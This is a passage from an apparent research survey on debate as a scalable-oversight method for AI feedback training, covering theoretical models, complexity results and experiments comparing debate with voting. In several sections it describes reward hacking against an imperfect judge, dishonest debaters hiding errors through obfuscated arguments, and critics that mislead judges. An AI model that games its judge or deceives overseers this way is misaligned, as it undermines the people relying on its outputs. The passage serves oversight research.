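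In the case that Young calls compositional, the best answer needs something from both models. A consent form for an operation, for example, must describe the medical risks correctly and satisfy the law. Young's construction scores an answer by the lower of two such qualities, each of which only one model can supply. Each model scores zero alone, but together they can reach 0.71 if A drafts the answer and B adds what is missing. As Young acknowledges, this score is not linear, so the closed form does not apply. B is also finishing A's draft here rather than attacking it. If B can write the combined answer once it has A's draft, its subspace limits what it would produce unaided, not what it can write.

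Young extends the model to debates of several rounds. In each round, B reveals the private direction closest to $w$, and A adds it to its own subspace. Young concludes that the number of useful rounds is at most the number of private directions, and so predicts that short debates are enough for two fine-tuned versions of one model. The rule as written behaves differently. B may reveal any direction in its subspace that is perpendicular to A's, including the mixture that points closest to $w$, so a single round transfers everything of value in those directions. Knowledge at an oblique angle to A's subspace never qualifies, and A never learns it, however many rounds they hold. (Young also uses the closed form to derive a rule for when to stop adding debaters.)

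### The incentive to win

If good answers need contributions from both models, rewarding each for beating the other may be counterproductive. Young shows this with a small game in which model A moves first and model B sees A's move. Each model either contributes its best private information or argues for its own position. The answer's score is $R$ if both contribute, $P$ if neither does, and $S$ if only one does, with $R > P > S$. Each model's payoff is that score, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if it argued for its own position.

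Suppose the scores are 1, 0.7 and 0.2. With a bonus of 0.2, B responds to a contribution by contributing, since 1 is better than 0.4. A expects this and contributes too, because arguing for itself would get it only 0.9. With a bonus of 0.5, B would still return a contribution, but A can now get 1.2 by arguing for itself. B's best response is then to argue for itself too, and the answer's score falls to 0.7. The agents cooperate only if $\lambda < R - P$, which is 0.3 here.

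Young equates $R - P$ with the debate advantage $\Delta$, so small advantages are fragile. In the earlier example with $K = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, any bonus above 0.006 would destroy the cooperation that the gain depends on.

Kenton and colleagues, who have run debate training experiments, have the opposite worry. They write in a post about the experiments that debate gives an accurate signal about correctness only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie.

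The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different jobs. Young's models write an answer together, and a model that holds back makes the answer worse. In Kenton and colleagues' scheme, the proposer writes the answer alone, and the critic contributes to the grade. After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first response. A critic with less reason to win might let errors pass. Young's game doesn't have this risk, because it has no errors to find and no judge to mislead. The game's bonus also rewards a model for arguing for itself whether or not it succeeds, whereas a real critic gains only if the judge rules for it.

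Some experimental evidence supports weaker incentives when the judge is weak. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models discussed expert-level questions they disagreed on, in front of a less capable judge. The judge was right 49.2% of the time when each model had to defend its first answer throughout, and 62.1% of the time when the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers.

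Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a judge with no ability of its own can only guess between two opposing answers, whereas cooperating models often agree on the right one before the judge has to decide. But they assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. This is a strong assumption in RLAIF, where training rewards the policy for whatever persuades the judge.

### Ambiguous principles

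Young proposes that debate could also add value when a principle is ambiguous, which Young defines as having more than one top-scoring answer. When the models share all their knowledge, debate and RLAIF both choose among the tied answers in proportion to how often the original model would have written them. If the original model writes one of two tied answers 3% of the time and the other 1%, both methods choose the first answer 75% of the time. Young suggests that when the models know different things, debate may break the tie by bringing out private knowledge, but does not prove this.

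The suggestion fits poorly with the rest of the model. The score $K$ already includes everything the principle rewards, and the judge applies it perfectly. A new fact could break a tie only by changing the scores, which would mean the judge had got them wrong. Debate may well help by resolving ambiguity, but it would help judges that misread answers or principles, and Young's model leaves such judges out.

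Young also states that detecting ambiguity is NP-hard (roughly, that no known method is fast in every case), so nobody can efficiently determine in advance whether debate would help. This claim rests on Young's earlier paper, *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), which treats a set of principles as a list of terms with two possible meanings each. "Helpful", for example, could mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. Some combinations of meanings conflict, and the paper proves that deciding whether any combination is consistent is NP-hard. Deciding whether all the consistent combinations agree is a separate problem, and the paper only conjectures its exact difficulty.

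Adding one more term that conflicts with nothing closes that gap. The principles then have two consistent readings exactly when the original ones had at least one, so detecting a second reading is NP-hard too. The step from a principle with two readings to a scoring rule with two top answers is still missing, because the two are not the same thing. Hardness in the worst case also doesn't prevent anyone from testing whether debate helps on a sample of questions with known answers.

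### Identical knowledge and an imperfect judge

The result most directly relevant to RLAIF is that debate's advantage is zero when the debaters have identical subspaces. Irving and colleagues had recommended using the same weights for both debaters to make them equally capable, and Young replies that this eliminates debate's advantage. Under Young's assumptions, copies of a model have the same subspace, so the result applies to them exactly.

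Young also states the result for models trained on the same data, which further assumes that the same data produce the same subspace. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small models that differed only in their training seed. Their predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started, and on rare words the predictions ended further apart than they began. The larger models converged faster, but the largest had only 410 million parameters, so current models may differ less. Young also lists randomness in training as one source of nonzero angles.

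Young also argues that models in general are converging, which would shrink the angles, but the evidence is mixed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models don't really resemble each other. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, though models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend for SVCCA, which compares subspaces as principal angles do, was among those that disappeared.

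Even accurate angles would not show whether two models make the same mistakes, although Young offers the theorem as an explanation for the growing correlation between frontier models' errors. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a counterexample in which two errors vary mostly in the same direction, so the angle between their main directions is zero, but the errors are statistically independent.

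These doubts about angles don't matter for copies of the same model, where the zero result depends on the judge. Young assumes that the judge scores perfectly, and argues that noise in its scores wouldn't matter when knowledge is shared, because both methods converge on the same answer. This is true only if the critic doesn't change the judge's errors.

Suppose two copies can produce any arrow in a plane. The true direction of quality is (1, 0), but the judge scores answers along (0.8, 0.6). Training with this judge leads the policy to the answer (0.8, 0.6), which gets a perfect reward but has a true quality of 0.8. If the policy began with the best answer, (1, 0), training would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 while lowering its quality from 1 to 0.8, which is reward hacking. Now suppose the critic's objections shift the judge's direction to (0.95, 0.31), so that the policy ends up with a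 true quality of 0.95. Debate has raised quality by 0.15 with $\eta = 0$, because the critic changed how the judge scored the answers, not which answers the copies could produce. A misleading critic could equally turn the judge away from the true direction.

Young also analyses a judge of this kind in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (2026), posted two days before the debate paper. It distinguishes the direction of true values, the direction a judge uses when it reads a principle, and the direction of the answers a model prefers by default. In its worked example, the model's default preferences have an alignment of only 0.1 with true values, while its judgments have an alignment of 0.95. Training the model on its own judgments raises the alignment of its preferences to 0.63 without outside information. With a bad principle, training lowers that alignment to −0.40.

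Young attributes the success of RLAIF to a gap between the knowledge a model has and the knowledge it uses. The debate theorem leaves out this gap because it assumes that single-model training already finds the best answer in the subspace. If asking a model to judge brings out knowledge that it doesn't use when writing, asking a copy to criticize might bring out more. But a better-worded principle might do the same for a single judge, with less computation.

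Even with an imperfect judge, the zero result means that a debate between copies cannot reach an answer outside the subspace they share. This limits held information, but not usable or surviving information. A critic may still help a judge recognize a good answer, or keep the policy from exploiting the judge's errors. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it classified answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition requires the proposer and critic to know different things. In the training run by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer and critic were copies, so Young's formula gives their debate a value of zero, but the debate reduced reward hacking.

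## Theorems on what debate lets a limited judge check

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, and we can use it to measure how much a debate between copies of a model can help. Its theorems on debate describe which questions a weak judge can settle when stronger models argue in front of it. None of them assumes that the debaters have private knowledge.

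### One adviser and two debaters

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser gives this judge a written solution, the judge can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A filled-in sudoku is such a proof, hard to find but easy to check. If two opposed debaters play optimally and take a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

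The second debater matters most for claims that something does not exist. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on vacation, and the judge can compare any two destinations. An adviser who proposes Alaska cannot show that no better destination exists. A rival who wins by naming a better one can test the claim, and if the rival plays perfectly and finds nothing, Alaska is the best choice. The judge's verdict then has the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $x$ is at least as good". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". The proof needs little beyond this and the standard result that such chains, with polynomially many links, can express every problem in PSPACE.

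Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", because they don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Finding one error among 1,024 numbers

Suppose a proposer claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, when the true total is 49,900. The judge has time to check one addition or look up one number in the list. In each round, the proposer splits the disputed range in half and states the sum of each half. If the two sums don't add up to the disputed total, the critic points this out, the judge checks that addition, and the debate ends. Otherwise the critic disputes one half, and the next round covers only that half.

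Say the proposer gives 24,000 and 26,000 as the sums of the two halves. These add up to the false total of 50,000, so at least one must be wrong. The critic has worked out that the second half comes to 25,900, and disputes the 26,000. Each round halves the disputed range, from 1,024 numbers to 512 and so on, until after ten rounds a single number is left, which the judge looks up.

A competent critic can always refute a false total with this procedure, because whenever the disputed sum is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. If the total is right, an honest proposer never gives the critic a winning move. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a huge number, where the judge ends up testing one number for primality.

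As with the 200-step proof, a judge with the critic's compute could have done the work itself, here by adding up the list. The theorem therefore shows that debate is valuable when the judge cannot do the work and nobody trusts the models that can, but not that debate beats a single model at equal compute.

### What the opponent is for

The critic in this example both finds the error and reports it. The proposer could find the same error by rechecking its own sums, so self-critique would be enough if the model were honest. But a judge cannot tell an honest report of "no errors" from a dishonest one, and a proposer that is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer gains by directing the judge to a correct addition. The judge therefore needs a critic that is rewarded when the proposer loses, which can be a copy of the proposer with the same weights.

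If the proposer writes out all its additions at the start, the critic has to speak only once, to name the wrong one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that removing rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge. More rounds are necessary when the full working is too long to write down.

A judge can sometimes verify a claim without a second debater. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge who can put random questions to a single untrusted prover can verify everything in PSPACE. The limit of NP for one adviser applies only if the judge asks no such questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the task. It fails if some steps require consulting a black box, such as a person's judgment. Competition between two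 provers overcomes this limitation.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, set out to recover the single prover, because they doubt that two debaters will really be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. Earlier work had proved that no single-prover method can handle every computation that consults a black box. They succeed for computations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. (They also succeed if the black box has a particular algebraic structure.)

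Suppose people have rated 1,024 passages of a contract, and a model reports the ratings. If the question is whether most passages are clear, and 90% are, then changing 5% of the ratings doesn't change the answer. A judge can check a random sample of the ratings. If more than 5% of the reported ratings were false, 60 random checks would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If the question is whether every passage is acceptable, a single false rating can change the answer, and a random sample will probably miss it, so the judge needs an opponent to point it out.

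RLAIF falls somewhere in between. A judge model is less of a black box than a person because the developers have its weights, so the older single-prover proofs might apply to it in principle. But they would have to treat each verdict as billions of arithmetic steps.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the example of the sum, the critic can work out which half is wrong, but critics can't always do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

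Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose prime factors nobody has been able to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number $X$ and that there are none above it. The honest debater can run a fast test that proves factors exist but doesn't reveal where they are. To dispute the false half at every split, the honest debater would have to factor the number. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end up at a candidate that isn't a factor, and lose.

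Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for ordinary questions. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with another subclaim. If the answer is wrong, the debater will almost certainly have assumed something false after enough steps, but it won't be able to identify which step was false either.

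A judge that rejects every long argument in which the critic suspects an error but can't find it will penalize correct but complicated answers, because correct arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a judge that accepts these arguments anyway rewards obfuscation.

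The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computation. In complexity terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. The problem could also undermine the use of debate to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) relies on the claim that a system that performs well in debate is mostly honest, which is false if obfuscation wins debates.

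### Doubly-efficient debate

The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues from 2023 prevents obfuscation by making the proposer write everything down. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out the whole computation or argument, including every point at which it relies on human judgment.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it directly depends on, and rules for the proposer if the step is correct.

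For a computation of $T$ steps, each debater needs time of order $T \log T$, roughly the time to run the computation once. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however large $T$ is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The RSA-2048 trick no longer works, because the dishonest proposer would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

Human judgments vary, so a second version has the proposer state probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the proposer reviews the literature on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study after estimating a 75% chance that a human rater would find it flawed. If the critic objects, raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning a debate in this version, but repeating the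 debate and taking the majority result raises that chance.

This version also assumes that small errors don't add up, meaning that if every judgment's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. With $K=1$ and the constants in the published protocol, however, the judge still needs about 20 million samples to settle one objection. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for the smallest constants, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

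The more serious limitation is that there must be a full argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. Some of what a model has learned may have no such argument, or only one that is too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they may overestimate how well debaters can predict human judgment.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that explore only a small part of the argument. They no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. It becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is:

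1. The proposer answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The proposer breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. The proposer bets on whether the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim was too high or too low. The bet pays according to the gap between that probability and the one that the new estimates imply.
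4. The proposer picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After $d$ levels, human judgment replaces the estimates and settles the last bet.

The proposer's winnings are the estimator's losses, and the stakes rise each round, so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

Suppose the proposer claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and divides the search for its smaller factor into four ranges. The estimator has run the fast test, which shows that one range must contain the factor, so it gives each subclaim of "no factor here" a probability of 75%. Together these estimates imply that the main claim is false, which matches the estimator's original answer. The proposer can gain only by finding a range where 75% is too high or too low. It has no information about where the factor is either, so on average it gains nothing.

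The same tactic also works against some correct arguments. If four subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs all four, a dishonest estimator can again give each 75%, say that exactly one is false, and declare the conclusion certainly wrong without being far off on any single subclaim. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that if each subclaim's probability is off by at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion's is off by at most $\rho\epsilon$. In this example $\rho$ is 4, and for an argument that needs 400 subclaims it is 400. But if two thirds of 400 studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is only 4. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence.

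The second assumption is that some available proposer can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. If both assumptions hold, an honest proposer can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. Without either assumption, for any proposer there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

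where $P(\text{correct})$ is how often the proposer answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A proposer that always lies gets at most $\eta$. If the arguments are unstable, the protocol may therefore fail to reward the truth, but it still doesn't reward lies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the proposer answers almost all questions correctly when it and the estimator have both settled on nearly their best strategies, with the estimator adapting to the proposer. This result bears on the surviving signal, which the theorems about copies did not address.

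The estimator's computation, however, grows with $2^{3q}$, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The reward for honesty can also be tiny. For the sum of 1,024 numbers, both halves must be right at each of ten levels, so $\rho$ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048, while the last bet can yield up to 1. An ordinary critic that can add handles this case much better.

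The proof also doesn't explain how to train such an estimator. It constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers, which shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that reinforcement learning will find it. When Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on the protocol, they did not reach the honest equilibrium. (The theorem itself needed repair: an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.)

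### How little the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. The proposer writes down the result of every elementary step, and the critic gives the position of a wrong one. The judge reads the position, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with $s$ elementary steps, this takes at most

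$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A million steps require 23 bits and a trillion require 43.

For harder problems, the debaters first hold a longer debate. The proposer then writes out, step by step, how the judge would evaluate that debate, and the critic points to an error in this evaluation. The judge only has to check one step of its own reasoning, as the proposer has described it, instead of the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the question's length. They also prove that the judge cannot read far fewer bits, since any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question requires reading about $\log_2 n$ bits.

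They conclude that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to the minimum than to a guaranteed maximum, because the upper limit rises with the number of steps, though very slowly.

The result concerns how much work the judge must do. It does not solve the obfuscation problem, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computation. It also requires them to know exactly how the judge works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still reduce the judge's work with realistic debaters, or with a language model as the judge.

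### Abstract debaters and real copies

Young correctly objects that debate theory "treats provers as abstract computational agents" and so has no measure of how much the debaters' knowledge differs. But debate can give a judge usable information without any such difference. Young's formula assigns no value to a debate between two identical copies, yet if the copies play optimally, Irving and colleagues' judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, rather than only those it can solve itself. The results are compatible because Young's judge can score answers without help, unlike Irving and colleagues' judge.

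The abstraction does leave out one way in which held information matters, because it assumes that an honest critic never shares the proposer's mistakes. If two real copies misread a number in the list the same way, the critic has no reason to dispute the total, and the judge accepts it. The same happens when both copies believe a false step in a proof. How well the theorems' results carry over to real models therefore depends on how often the critic shares the proposer's mistakes.

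## Discussion against voting and longer thinking at equal cost

Five models that discuss a question usually do better than one model that answers it once, but they also use more computation. Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven benchmarks to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of drawing more answers. On average, a lone agent was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents were right 71.5% of the time after two rounds of discussion. But when the same five agents voted on their first answers, before reading one another's, they were right 74.7% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore splits the apparent gain of 4.5 points into a gain of 7.6 from drawing more answers and a loss of 3.1 from discussing them.

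### Five agents and a panel vote

The five agents were copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In one form of discussion, every agent read all the others' answers; in another, each read only some of them; and in a third, a central agent combined the answers. Each form was run with two, three or five rounds, giving nine kinds of debate per model. None matched the vote's average. The best debate reached 73.8% with Qwen and 69.9% with Llama, compared with 76.9% and 72.4% for the vote.

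With Qwen, debate trails the vote only because of one benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the debate method with the best average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without the arithmetic benchmark. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, but the five agents averaged 54% after their first exchange. The martingale theorem predicts no change on average, so it does not explain this drop.

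The comparison favors debate. If prompts and answers are equally long, two rounds of discussion among five agents take about as much compute as 35 independent answers, but the voting panel had only five. Yet the two-round debate in which all agents read each other's answers beat voting in only six of the 14 pairings of model and benchmark, and a larger panel might have beaten debate in some of those six.

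The scoring method can change whether voting or debate wins. Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate on grade-school mathematics problems by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they scored the same benchmark with a parser from earlier work, which often failed to find a correct answer in the text, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of the gains in earlier debate papers may therefore have come from agents rewriting their answers in a form the parser could read.

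The pattern held for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate were within half a point on both benchmarks tested, and with GPT-4 they were within about a point on all four. When the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat the vote on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still slightly below the initial vote.

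One counterexample is *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested models on inferring product attributes from text and images. Two copies of GPT-4o that debated for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, against 86.7% for a vote over ten separate runs and 85.7% for a single run. Both methods made ten model calls, but the debaters also read each other's messages. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a vote using the same compute as the debate would have included up to 18 runs, or about 14 if prompts and answers were equally long. The debate's 1.2-point lead might disappear against a vote of that size.

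*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting overall, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate might be worth running only on questions where it would correct the vote, if these could be identified in advance. The researchers looked for such questions using only the outputs of a three-way vote, but found cases where debate was safe, not where it was useful.

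### Labelling preferences

One of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, tests the same task that a model performs in RLAIF. It contains pairs of texts, and a person marked one text in each pair as more helpful or less harmful. Choi and colleagues showed the agents 300 of these pairs in random order, asked which text was "relatively more helpful and/or harmless", and counted how often the group agreed with the person.

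| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 47.7% | 44.4% |
| Panel vote | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 49.7–50.7% | 52.3–52.7% |
| Debate, each reads some others | 47.3–48.3% | 52.7–54.0% |
| Debate through a central agent | 46.7–48.3% | 44.3–49.0% |

With Llama, debate without a central agent beat the vote in all six versions. The largest gap, 54.0% for debate against 49.7% for the vote, would matter if it were real. If a label matches the human choice with probability $p$, and the text it picks earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the text people prefer earns $2p-1$ more on average. This difference is 0.08 with the debate's labels and slightly less than zero with the vote's.

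The sample is too small to establish the difference, though. With 300 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 2.9 points, and the gap of 4.3 points amounts to 13 pairs. Both methods labelled the same pairs, so the significance of the gap depends on how often they disagreed. A net difference of 13 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if they disagreed on no more than about 44 of the 300, and two methods that both score near chance could easily disagree on more. The 54.0% is also the best of nine debate scores and is within 1.4 standard errors of chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of four points would take about 2,500 pairs if the two methods' errors were unrelated, and fewer if they overlapped.

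A lone Llama agent scored 44.4%, which is worse than guessing, possibly because some of its outputs contained no readable choice. The average individual score rose to 50.6% after the first exchange, but discussion may have led agents to state a choice more often without improving the choices they made.

GPT-4 did somewhat better than chance, and with it the order reversed, as the vote scored 56.1% and debate scored between 54.6% and 55.8%. These measurements therefore favor neither method on the one task that resembles reward labelling. They mostly show that the judges were poor, which the instruction may partly explain, since it doesn't say how to choose between a helpful text and a harmless one.

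### Equal thinking budgets

A vote is only one way to spend extra computation. Tran and Kiela compared group arrangements with one model that thinks for longer, on questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and gave each arrangement the same total allowance of thinking tokens. In their debate, two copies answer, each reads the other's answer and offers an improved one, and an aggregator picks between them. In their ensemble, several copies answer separately and a judge picks one. These are the averages over four models and two benchmarks:

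| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single model leads at budgets of 500 tokens or more, by at most three points. Debate's large lead at 100 tokens comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, where debate scored 64.9% and the single model 36.8%. But the limit was not strictly enforced for Gemini, and the interface counted 317 thinking tokens for debate there and 84 for the single model. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, where the limit was strict, debate led by one to four points at 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token budget because it is too small for either arrangement to reason usefully.

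Token use was not equal in practice at the larger allowances either, because a model may stop early. On the harder benchmark, MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model working alone with an allowance of 10,000 tokens used 724 and was right 41.7% of the time. Debate with the same model used 2,506 tokens and was right 36.0% of the time. This is strong evidence against debate in this setting, because the model working alone was more accurate and used fewer tokens.

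Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is the most persistent exception. Debate beat the plain single model at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, but its reported token use was three times as high. When Tran and Kiela instructed a single model to list ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5% with about half of debate's tokens. Most of debate's advantage may therefore have come from making Gemini think for longer, which an added instruction can also do.

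This version of debate also omits the objections that the theorems on debate rely on. Each critic is prompted to output only its improved answer, so the aggregator chooses between two answers without reading any objections. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether arguments help a judge.

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction about damaged context with Qwen3-30B and a chain of agents that each handle one step of a plan. They let the model write its thinking, altered that text, and had it answer from the result. With the thinking intact, the single model scored 26.0% and the chain 22.9%. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the chain led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the chain slightly ahead, but with deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single model still led at the heaviest level of damage. A long, rambling answer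 given to a judge resembles added irrelevant sentences more than random tokens, so the chain's advantage may not matter much for reward labels.

### Debate against a curve

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measures how accuracy grows as a single model draws more answers and votes over them, then compares debate with this voting curve at the same token count. The test used Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question and were right 56.7% of the time. The voting curve gives 58.1% at that token count, and voting over 16 answers had already reached that accuracy with 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from −6.5 to +3.5 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit for this model but not a small one.

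A second control replaced each peer's message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original length. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, a difference of about four questions, so the content of the messages contributed very little to the debate's accuracy.

Discussion did make the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five copies ended the debate with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. In Kenton and colleagues' reward scheme, a split among the judge's votes gives only a partial reward. If the voters talked before voting, many of those partial rewards would probably become full rewards for wrong answers.

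The same paper re-examines nine published studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Groups beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could draw several answers. On average, groups scored 4.2 points lower than single models given several draws or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, so this average is not an estimate for the whole field.

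All of these tests give every agent the same evidence. Under the theorems, agents with different evidence can gain information from one another by communicating, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task to test whether they do. Five agents choose among four candidates. Each agent sees four shared criteria that favour a decoy, plus two of six further criteria that favour the right candidate. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate answers at nearly the same cost.

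Communication beat voting by a wide margin. But guessing would have scored 25%, and a single copy that saw all the criteria scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Every agent mentioned everything it alone knew in only 6% of cases. Giving all the evidence to one model is much better when possible, at least with a model this small.

### A long ledger

The clearest gain from splitting up work comes from Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as the release of a sum put on hold several steps before. The single agent kept everything in one growing conversation. The chain of agents started a fresh conversation every five transactions, with a note of about 300 tokens carrying over the balance, the open holds and the latest transactions.

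The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. The final balance was exactly right in this many of 100 ledgers:

| Transactions | Single agent | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Anchan and Sen predicted a crossover at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledger they ran may therefore not lie beyond the crossover, and they didn't test the single agent's predicted lead on anything shorter. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so "prediction" is slightly too strong a word.

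At 20 transactions, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. At 100, they wrote about the same number, and the chain read only a tenth as many because it didn't have to reread the whole history at each step. The chain's win at 100 transactions is therefore hard to attribute to extra computation.

Any gain from clearing the context doesn't favor deliberation, since a single model could clear its own context in the same way. In RLAIF, a judge facing a 200-step proof might do better to check it in short sections, with a fresh context each time. A critic should have to outperform that judge, not one that reads the entire proof in a single pass.

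### From answers to verdicts

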